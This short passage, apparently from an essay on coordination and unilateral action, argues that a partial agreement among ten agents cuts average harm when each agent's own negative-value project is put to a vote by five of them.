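A partial agreement does more good when the harms accumulate. If the ten agents instead have separate projects worth −1 each, and the same five vote on each of their own projects, the average harm falls from 1.6 to about 0.95. The five can prevent most of the harm from their own projects without persuading anyone else.
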